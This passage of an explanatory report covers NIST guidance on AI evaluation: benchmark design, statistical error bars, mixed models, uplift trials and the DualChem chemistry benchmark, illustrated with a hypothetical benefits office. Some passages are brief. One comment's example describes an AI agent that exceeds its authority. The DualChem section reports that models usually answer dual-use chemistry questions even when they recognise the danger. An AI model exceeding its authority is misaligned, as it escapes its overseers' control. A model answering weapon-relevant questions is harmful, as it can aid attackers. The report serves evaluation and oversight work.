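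NIST treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model that can search the web may find the answers to a public test. That is unlikely here because the office's claims are private. However, a model with web access could look up the current eligibility rules, which would be helpful if the finished system will do the same. The office would record whether it allowed web access in the test and whether it plans to allow it afterwards, so that readers can see any difference.

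The office has more to decide if the system is an agent that can also open linked records and write to claimants for missing documents. NIST discusses the software that connects an agent to its tools, limits on tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), time and money, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. Without such limits, one product could beat another just by spending ten times as much on each claim. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that works on standards for the behaviour of AI agents, called the draft's coverage of agents "thorough and timely".

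NIST also recommends debugging the evaluation itself. In the earlier comparison with HELM, for example, models probably lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes another case, in which the alliance tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to buyers. The automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which staff found only by reading the raw replies.

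The alliance also used a "judge model", a second language model that grades the answers. It warned that the company behind a judge model may withdraw it, which would break the test. An office that uses one to grade summaries would then have to find a replacement and check that it grades about as strictly as the old one.

By the end of this stage, the benefits office would have a record of the exact instructions, the model version, the date, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts per claim and the rule for handling badly formatted replies. Staff could then repeat the test a year later and know that any change in the score came from the model or the claims.

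### Analysing and reporting

If a model sorts 86 percent of 500 claims correctly, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. NIST advises evaluators to report this uncertainty as a confidence interval or a standard error. It arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and because another 500 claims might have been easier or harder. NIST warns that the calculation may leave out other influences, such as the format of the instructions. The office can get a rough idea of their effect by rewording the instructions and rerunning the test, a simple sensitivity analysis.

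NIST also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions as well as the total. This would let a benefits office see whether most of the errors fall on, say, disability claims. NIST lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. The office could not publish transcripts containing claimants' medical and financial details, but it could keep those for auditors and publish transcripts from a smaller set of invented claims.

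The final practice is to make qualified claims, which go no further than what the test covered. The benefits office might report that a named version of the model "chose the same queue as our caseworkers for 86 percent of 500 closed claims from 2025, all in English, with a margin of error of three points". A vendor would probably prefer "86 percent accurate at handling benefit claims". That wording could lead a manager to use the model for Spanish-language claims or to decide who is eligible, neither of which the office tested.

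### What the public comments asked for

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, although they may be subject to public disclosure. This section covers only comments that the commenters posted themselves, which may not be typical. AI companies may have asked for quite different changes.

All three comments welcome the draft and ask NIST to widen Practice 1.1, on defining the objective, but they differ on what to add.

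The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. They tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and scored them on twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

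Suppose two models each sort 86 percent of the benefits office's claims correctly, so a single run gives them the same score. One always fails on the same 70 claims, perhaps those with handwritten forms, so the office can send such claims to a clerk. The other fails on a different 70 each time, so the office cannot tell in advance which claims need a clerk.

NIST's draft mentions repeated attempts, but according to the researchers it mainly treats them as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement. The office could afford five runs through 500 short claims, which is 2,500 brief replies. Repetition would be much harder to afford for agents that work on a task for hours, where five attempts might use up the whole testing budget. The researchers call their findings preliminary and are recommending their own method, but the problem they describe follows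 from the arithmetic whichever measures NIST prefers.

**Discrimination.** The fair housing letter has 18 signatories, including the civil-liberties group CDT and the privacy group EPIC. The National Fair Housing Alliance led the effort, according to EPIC (2026). After its own housing test, the alliance concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when an evaluator chooses what to measure. If nobody considers discrimination at that stage, even a well-run test can miss it.

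The signatories want evaluators in fields such as housing, health and employment to check for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when the system gives different answers to the same case because of a trait such as race or sex. The benefits office could test for this by changing only the claimant's name and seeing whether the queue changes. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral has worse results for one group. To find that, the office would have to compare error rates between groups, and 500 claims may be too few if some groups are small.

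The letter also calls for legal and compliance staff to help set objectives, for more testing methods in high-stakes uses, including human review and field tests, and for advice on what to do when a test finds harm. It asks NIST to "require" some of these steps, which NIST cannot do in a voluntary guide, though an agency could adopt them as its own policy.

The Box Commons wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate objective. Its examples include an agent that exceeds its authority and one that fails to bring in a person when somebody is in crisis. A claimant might tell a benefits chatbot that she has no money for food tonight, and a test of eligibility questions would not cover that. The group also asked how often evaluators should repeat a test, how the practices apply when a result leads to a certificate, and how to explain results to non-technical readers such as insurers.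 It has an interest in the certification question because it promotes independent certification of AI agents.

The request for reliability fits the guide best, because an evaluator can measure much of it by running the same benchmark several times. Part of the discrimination request fits too, because an evaluator can change the name in a test question and ask it again. The fair housing signatories want high-stakes systems monitored after launch, which is a different activity from benchmark testing. CAISI has said that it expects to write guidelines for further types of evaluation.

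There is no revised draft, so no visible change can be credited to any of the comments. In July, however, NAAIMES referred readers seeking advice on testing agents to the work of Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers, as well as to AI 800-2.

### How the draft compares with the White House's request

The White House wanted guidelines that would serve agencies' missions and help them check compliance with existing law. NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testers. Technical staff at a federal agency that deploys a chatbot can therefore use the guide. The announcement mentions neither federal agencies nor the Action Plan, but NIST made that connection in its March slides.

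The guide's origins help explain this. CAISI drew on its experience of testing the most capable models with leading US AI organisations, and on measurement research at NIST. In December 2025 it also met network members and industry representatives in San Diego, at the time of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss automated evaluation. NIST (2026) said that the preliminary consensus at the meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. These are good sources of advice on running a benchmark properly, but people who run benefits offices would have raised different problems.

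One of those problems is that a suitable benchmark may not exist. The fair housing signatories found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect discrimination in regulated fields, and asked NIST to put resources into new ones. A benefits office would probably also lack a suitable benchmark for its own claims, and would need help building a test as well as running one.

The draft is weaker on compliance with existing law. The signatories considered its guidance on testing for civil-rights effects insufficient, and civil rights law is one of the main areas a benefits agency would have to check. NIST could address much of this without rewriting the guide. In a short companion for agencies, it could explain which laws a test might bear on and when to involve a lawyer, and work through one case, such as claims sorting, from start to finish.

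A later NIST document comes closer to meeting the request for agencies' "own evaluations". On 7 August 2026 NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) as an initial public draft, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on what the organisation wants to measure. The framework applies to many kinds of AI, so the benefits office could use it for both sorting and summarising.

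A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights warned that, under frameworks of this kind, organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The commentator thought NIST was trying to avoid this by having organisations settle their objectives first. That would help only if staff set the objectives honestly, and a manager who has already promised to launch a chatbot has a reason to choose easy ones.

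### The other documents NIST counts

In the March slides, NIST put several other documents under the recommendation on guidelines for federal agencies:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluations | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI after deployment | Published, March 2026 |
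| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft, as of March 2026 |
| Agent security guidelines | Protecting AI agents from attack | Upcoming, as of March 2026 |
| Anti-distillation guidelines | Stopping rivals from copying a model by training on its answers | Upcoming, as of March 2026 |

The two published documents are useful after a test or a launch. NIST presents AI 800-3 as a way to understand and communicate benchmark results. In AI 800-4, which covers monitoring after launch, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call best practices "nascent". An agency designing its first test therefore has only drafts to work from. NIST plans the anti-distillation guidelines for AI developers, so they seem unlikely to help an agency evaluate anything.

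It is also generous to count the Cyber AI Profile. It applies NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three ways: protecting an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. The benefits office could use it to consider whether an outsider might tamper with its claims model or steal claimants' data, but not to find out whether the model sorts claims correctly.

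In January 2026 NIST published another security document, a draft outline of "control overlays", which adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Federal agencies already work with that catalogue, so they may find the overlays easier to adopt than a new framework.

### The "zero draft" standard

NIST has a separate project to write a general standard for testing AI. The project is part of its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in March 2025, four months before the Action Plan. The pilot aims to speed up standards-making by giving a standards organisation a developed text to start from. One of its first two topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

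NIST released a detailed outline of the testing standard and asked for comments by 12 September 2025 (NIST, 2025). The standard would provide a general framework for designing tests of particular systems, and would fit with existing and future international standards. The *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are not yet mature. This sensibly avoids locking a bad test into the standard, but an agency would still have to find its methods elsewhere.

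Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, commented that evaluation covers more than these four activities. It listed others, including exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact, both of which would matter for the case-file summaries.

By late March 2026, NIST had released only the outline and listed the full draft text as a next step. It plans to revise that text with public input and then submit it to a standards organisation led by the private sector, which could develop it into a voluntary standard on a timetable NIST would not control. In its slides, NIST counted the project under a different recommendation, on US influence in international standards bodies, so it does not present the project as guidance for federal agencies.

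## NIST's statistical method for reading benchmark scores

When the benefits office's model sorts 86 percent of 500 closed claims correctly, the office may want to know how well the model does on those 500 claims, or how well it will do on the claims that arrive next month. The score is 86 percent either way, but the margin of error differs, and evaluators often don't say clearly which one they are reporting.

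*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all possible questions similar to those in the set. CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced the work.

### Why one score has two error bars

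Someone estimating accuracy on the fixed set of questions has to allow only for variation between runs. Estimating generalized accuracy also means allowing for the choice of questions.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, an AI model attempts each question ten times. It gets 60 questions right every time, 20 wrong every time, and the remaining 20 right half the time, so its score is 70 percent.

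The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. To calculate it, call the number of questions N, the number of runs per question K, and the model's chance of answering a given question correctly p. Two more quantities come from p:

- W is the variation within questions, the average of p × (1 − p). A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to it.
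- B is the variation between questions, the average squared distance of p from the overall score.

The formulas are then:

Standard error of benchmark accuracy = √( W / (N × K) )

Standard error of generalized accuracy = √( B / N + W / (N × K) )

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the formula for a fixed set of questions, and *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives the one for the wider population.

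In the example, only the 20 half-right questions contribute to W. Each adds 0.25, so W, the average over all 100 questions, is 0.05. For B, 60 questions lie 0.3 above the overall score, 20 lie 0.2 below it and 20 lie 0.7 below it, so the average squared difference is 0.16. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. For generalized accuracy it is √(0.16 / 100 + 0.05 / 1,000), or about 4.1 points.

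Evaluators usually report a 95 percent interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If they repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value. Here the intervals are 70 percent plus or minus 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 70 percent plus or minus 8 points for generalized accuracy.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the runs. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the ten runs on each question, takes the standard deviation of those 100 averages and divides it by √100. The averages already include the variation between runs, so the evaluator doesn't need to add W. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs at least two runs per question because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, noise cannot be measured from a single run.

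With enough runs, the error of benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero. The error of generalized accuracy falls only from 4.6 points with one run to 4.1 with ten, and it cannot drop below 4.0 because the benchmark has only 100 questions. Halving this error would take about 400 questions.

Two shortcuts give wrong results. The first is to treat the 1,000 replies as 1,000 separate questions, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. That is twice the correct value for benchmark accuracy and about a third of the correct value for generalized accuracy. The second is to turn down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, so that every run gives the same result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and may only move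 the variation from runs to questions. If the 20 half-right questions became ten that the model always gets right and ten that it always gets wrong, the standard error of generalized accuracy would rise from 4.1 to 4.6 points. The score can also change. When Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, its score on a reasoning test fell from 29.0 to 24.8 percent.

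### What happens to a three-point lead

Suppose a rival product scores 73 percent on the same 100 questions, and its vendor advertises the lead. The rival behaves just like the first product, except that it always correctly answers three questions that the first always gets wrong.

| What the buyer wants to know | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better on these 100 questions | 1.0 point | 1 to 5 points ahead |
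| Which is better on similar questions, combining each product's own error | 5.6 points | 8 behind to 14 ahead |
| Which is better on similar questions, comparing answers question by question | 2.0 points | 1 behind to 7 ahead |

The rival model is better on the fixed set of questions, but it might be no better on new ones, because the only evidence for its advantage comes from three questions.

The question-by-question comparison, which statisticians call a paired comparison, gives a much narrower interval than combining the two products' separate errors. Mostly the same questions are hard for both products, so a difficult set lowers both scores, and subtracting one result from the other cancels that effect. Miller calls this a "free" gain for anyone who compares two models on the same questions. If the pattern of answers stayed the same, a buyer would need about 1,350 questions to confirm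 a three-point lead from the separate errors, but only about 200 with a paired comparison.

HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. For two models that each get about half of them right, Wang calculates that a lead must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if their answers aren't paired by question. Pairing the answers and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A vendor could also get a three-point lead by luck, because a model's score varies from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times each on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts about following instructions, and each model's best and worst runs differed by between 5.6 and 8.3 points.

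The more products an agency compares, the more likely it is to find a false winner, because each added product creates more pairs to test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models that produced at least one false difference 19 percent of the time, although each single test had only a 5 percent risk. The paper also compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Of the 15 possible pairs, five looked significantly different when tested one at a time, and three still did after a correction for the number of pairs. An agency comparing six bids should make that correction before ranking them.

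### Which accuracy an agency needs

Wang argues that the error of benchmark accuracy is enough only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public. The benefits office might have a few such cases, such as a list of 40 standard questions that its chatbot must always answer correctly, or a fixed set that it reruns after each software update to see whether anything broke. But it needs generalized accuracy to choose a product, because the product will handle new claims.

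An estimate of generalized accuracy depends on the easily overlooked assumption that the questions are a random sample of the population the evaluator has in mind. If the office took all 500 claims from one branch in March, the interval applies only to March claims at that branch, not to the rush after a factory closes. Many benchmark designers use whatever questions are easiest to get, which creates the same problem, and the formula's output does not show it.

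The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times larger. An office that tests a model on 500 claims from 150 households will likewise overestimate the precision of its score if it treats the claims as independent.

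### The mixed model

The formulas so far analyse each AI model separately. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which analyses many AI models' answers to many questions together. Other fields use the technique routinely but AI evaluators rarely do, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

For right-or-wrong answers, a GLMM usually works with log-odds. If a chatbot has a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. An even chance has log-odds of zero. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so adding to them or subtracting from them never produces a probability above 100 percent or below zero. The basic equation is:

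log-odds that AI model m answers question i correctly = a(m) + b(i)

Here a(m) is the AI model's ability, and b(i) is the effect of the question, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. A chatbot with an ability of 0.85 has a 70 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. On a hard question with an effect of −2, its log-odds are −1.15, or a 24 percent chance. On an easy question with an effect of +2, its chance is about 95 percent.

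The word "mixed" means that the two terms are treated differently. Each AI model's ability is a fixed number, because the evaluator wants to know about those particular models. The question effects are random draws, usually from a bell curve centred on zero, because the questions represent a wider population of questions. Software estimates the abilities and the width of the curve together.

To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator then averages the chatbot's chance of success over the whole curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the chatbot with a 70 percent chance on an average question has a generalized accuracy of about 63 percent, because its chance of success falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

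The method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and it separates variation across questions from inconsistency on the same question. It also requires more assumptions. The question effects have to roughly follow a bell curve. In the basic form, the evaluator also assumes that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for the others. Questions that belong together, such as several about the same passage, need an extra term for the group.

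Other researchers have used the same kind of statistical model on AI systems. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 test items in nine subtests, with a random effect for each item and each subtest. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random effect for each prompt because the study tests systems repeatedly on the same prompts under different settings.

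### Checking the fit

NIST sees it as an advantage that evaluators can test some of these assumptions, and that a failed test can expose a badly designed benchmark. One test is to simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with real results that were not used to fit it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes such a test on models of how AI judges rate proposals. It compares 3,000 new ratings per judge with 500 datasets simulated from each fitted model, without refitting the models.

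The benefits office could do the same with a second round of runs. It might count the claims that a product sorts correctly every time, then check whether the artificial results contain about as many. The invented 70 percent example would probably fail this check. A wide bell curve can imitate the questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, but it would not be expected to put 20 questions at exactly one half.

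Some errors produce no warning. In one of Mandujano Reyes's analyses, the software estimated the variation between groups of questions as zero, in effect dropping those groups. In another, a mixed model with a term for each subject but none for each question gave a standard error about a fifth too large. A small agency that adopts the method needs someone who would notice errors like these.

### What NIST's own demonstration found

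Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, accessed through the developers' public interfaces. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages.

On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of method hardly changed the scores but changed the intervals a lot. NIST compared two alternatives with the simple average, whose standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, they were valid, but repeated runs narrowed them and the GLMM narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy,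 as the two invented products do.

NIST estimated that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. The benefits office should therefore be careful about letting caseworkers guess which claims are safe to automate.

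A set of the AI models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table questions, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, they were less consistent between attempts, and their scores varied less from question to question. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure this kind of inconsistency between attempts.

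### When a simpler method will do

If two products answer the same few hundred questions several times each, the office can average the runs and compare the products question by question in a spreadsheet. Mandujano Reyes shows that when there are only two AI models, this paired comparison gives the same answer as a linear mixed model, which is similar to a GLMM but works directly on scores. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a slide deck for a talk, calls Miller's formulas correct but "very myopic" and argues that generalized linear models already "solve nearly all the variations of this problem". Those models do cover more cases, but an office comparing two bids may not encounter any of the additional ones.

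The standard formulas become unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that they usually produce error bars far too small on such tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the factor of 1.96 when samples are large. Suppose a product sorts 27 of 30 claims correctly. The usual formula gives an interval from 79 to 101 percent, but a score above 100 percent is impossible. The Wilson interval, an older formula that corrects for small samples, gives 74 to 97 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on tests of 15 to 100 questions. It also warns against bootstrapping, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data.

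A GLMM does not solve this problem, because it is hard to fit to small datasets. Arawjo also notes that Keller and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong data and acknowledge the limits of conventional statistics on very small benchmarks.

The mixed model is worth the trouble when there are many AI models, when questions come in groups, or when products have not all answered the same questions. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that simple averages can fail badly when results have many gaps and the questions vary in difficulty, because a product that happened to get the easy claims looks better than it is. The paper recommends item response theory, which is closely related to the GLMM and is used by exam boards to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability.

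Wang is more doubtful about estimates of question difficulty. When an AI model's answers vary a lot from run to run, a small number of questions gives no reliable signal, and an evaluator can't tell whether a question is at fault or the model was unlucky. NIST had data from 22 AI models, which is close to the best case. An office with three products and one run of each should not read much into which claims look hard.

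### What an error bar leaves out

Statistical analysis cannot fix a test that measures the wrong ability or has errors in its answer key. Suppose that in the invented benchmark, ten of the 20 questions the model always gets wrong have a faulty key, and the model in fact answered them correctly every time. Its true score is 80 percent. The interval for generalized accuracy, 62 to 78 percent, does not include that score, and the interval for benchmark accuracy falls much further below it. More runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong score.

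Repeated runs can help to find such questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which a strong model gave mostly the same answer and was nearly always marked wrong. They found 18, and a person had to check them all by hand to find that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous and that the model had simply got the other ten wrong.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot. If badly worded instructions lower a model's score by ten points, they will probably lower it by about that much on every run, so the confidence interval stays narrow but is centered too low.

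AI judges add their own error. If the office has a language model grade its case summaries and that judge favours one product's style, grading more summaries won't remove the bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds that only adding more judges reduces it. Checking that the judge usually agrees with people is not enough either. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that the risk of a false result was often highest when the agreement score was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers normally call almost perfect. The office can correct for this by having people grade a random sample of the summaries, measuring the judge's bias on that sample and adjusting all the scores for it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, which a small office could manage in a day.

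A margin of error for one benchmark also doesn't show how a model would score on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests five AI models on four safety-related benchmarks, each with four versions of the surrounding software and instructions. About 59 percent of the random variation came from particular models doing better or worse on particular benchmarks. The exact share is unreliable because the study covered only five models, but this fits Desai and colleagues' finding that safety benchmarks often give conflicting results.

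Accuracy may also be the wrong basis for choosing which system to buy. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) credits AI 800-3 with making benchmark statistics more rigorous, but argues that even rigorous accuracy figures are not enough to decide whether to let an AI agent act, because they do not show whether anybody could catch its errors. For example, two claim-sorting systems could both score 86 percent with the same margin of error. One might leave the queue blank when it fails, so a clerk picks up the claim, while the other might put an urgent claim in the routine queue, where nobody looks at it for three weeks.

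## Measuring uplift and performance after deployment

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plans to use AI to screen food imports, spot signs of harm in reports about products, and check nutrition labels. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reported that the output will inform the agency's scientists, not replace them, so food safety depends on how those scientists use it.

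The same goes for the benefits office's case summaries. Suppose caseworkers who read whole files miss a decisive fact in 10 files out of 100, and the AI omits one from 14 summaries out of 100. Caseworkers who go back to the file whenever a summary looks thin might catch half of the omissions and miss 7. Those who trust the summaries would miss all 14. The model's score is the same in both cases, but the office makes fewer mistakes than before in the first and more in the second.

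### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have the AI with similar people who don't. NIST published a draft guide to such studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, with comments due by 22 February 2027. Agencies will therefore have no final version until at least nineteen months after the Action Plan. An agency that wants to run a study sooner can use methods from medicine, where researchers settled most of the basic steps decades ago.

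The benefits office would first write down its main outcome, such as the share of claims that caseworkers decide correctly. It would then recruit caseworkers and use a computer to randomly assign half to work with the AI summaries and half without them. If staff could volunteer for the AI group, the most motivated and perhaps the fastest would join it, and the office would mistakenly attribute their speed to the software. At the end, senior caseworkers would grade the decisions without knowing which group had made them.

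The comparison group should have whatever people would use if the AI didn't exist. If caseworkers can already search files by keyword, those in the comparison group should keep that tool, because taking it away would make the AI look better than it is. In studies of whether AI helps people acquire dangerous knowledge, researchers usually give the comparison group internet access, since an attacker would have it.

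Some people in the AI group will stop using the tool. The office should still count them in that group, a rule that medical researchers call intention to treat. If 10 of 30 caseworkers give up on the summaries because checking them takes too long, excluding them would limit the measurement to people the tool suits.

In a 2025 METR trial of this kind, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent. An agency that only surveyed its staff about a new tool could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

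The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the 19 percent result is weak evidence about later tools. Repeating the trial was hard, and in February 2026 METR said it was changing the design, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them is likely to underestimate the uplift. An agency can get the most reliable comparison by running a trial before it gives the tool to everyone.

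### How many people it takes

Uplift studies often need more people than agencies expect. For an outcome that each participant either achieves or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

People per group = 7.85 × ( p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q) ) / (p − q)²

Here p is the success rate without the AI and q is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one when none exists.

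Suppose caseworkers decide 90 percent of claims correctly and the office hopes for 95 percent with the AI. The formula gives about 430 claims per group, which would be enough if a different person decided each claim. But a careful caseworker tends to be careful on every file, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. If each caseworker decides 20 claims and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the office needs about 1,250 claims and 63 caseworkers in each group.

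Few local offices could assign 126 caseworkers to a trial. METR's design needs fewer people because it randomises tasks instead of people. Each caseworker would handle some files with the summaries and some without, so differences in skill between caseworkers would largely cancel out. However, a caseworker who learns from the summaries where to look in a file will also get better at the files that have none, which will shrink the measured uplift.

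The office could also choose a finer measure than right or wrong, such as minutes per file. Small differences in time are easier to detect, but time alone is a poor main outcome because the quickest caseworkers may be the ones who never check the summary. The office would want to report both accuracy and time, and to name its main outcome before seeing the data.

### A trial with laboratory novices

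Security officials also use the word "uplift" for the help that AI gives to a person trying to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of uplift with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They did physical laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use large language models, while the other had the internet but no language models.

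The main outcome was completing the core of the whole process. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without. One more success in the group with AI would have nearly closed the gap.

The Wilson method for small samples gives a plausible range of 2 to 13 percent for the true completion rate with AI. This is enough to reject the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into competent virologists under the trial's conditions. The difference between the groups is much less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better, and a 7-point gain would mean AI had doubled the completion rate.

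The trial was too small to detect such a doubling reliably. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part. With 76 or 77 per group, the chance of detecting it was little better than one in four, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no difference.

The individual tasks gave more information, because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest loss and a large gain. The researchers also chose this analysis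 after seeing the data. Such post-hoc analyses are useful for planning the next trial, but they deserve less trust than the outcome the researchers had committed to, because there are always several ways to combine the data and some will look more interesting than others.

A manager deciding whether to buy the system would look at the lower end of that interval, see that the system might not help or might make performance worse, and decide against it. A security official would look at the upper end, because she can't treat a model as harmless while a 2.6-fold increase remains possible. NIST's final guide will be more useful if it helps readers with either purpose, since the same trial can justify both not buying a system and treating it as a possible danger.

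Later models have also overtaken the ones in Hong and colleagues' trial, which ran between June and August 2025. METR estimates that leading models can now complete coding tasks several times longer than they could then. Coding is very different from growing cells, so this doesn't show that uplift in the laboratory has risen, but the trial isn't evidence that current models are safe. People have had another year of practice with chatbots too, which may help novices question them better and get more out of them.

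The time uplift trials take is a lasting difficulty. Recruiting people, training them in laboratory safety, waiting for cells to grow and analysing the results takes months, and developers may release several new models in that time.

### DualChem

A benchmark is much faster to run. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other infrastructure for AI, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

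Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem contains "dual-use" questions, which a legitimate chemist might ask but which could also help someone make a weapon. They cover molecular design, chemical synthesis, and information handling. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train models on it.

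Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions, partly to see whether they got the chemistry right. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between the best and the typical model is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The other was judgment. Scale compared the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was with those of human experts, and found large differences. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". If that holds up, it matters more than the accuracy figures, because a developer who trains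 a model to recognise dangerous questions may wrongly assume that it will decline them.

Scale produced these results on its own private test, so outsiders can't easily check them. The company also has a commercial interest. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said Scale could repeat the exercise "across any domains" the government cares about, which would bring it a good deal of business. CAISI's involvement offers some reassurance, but it would help if CAISI or another tester ran the models independently and published the scores.

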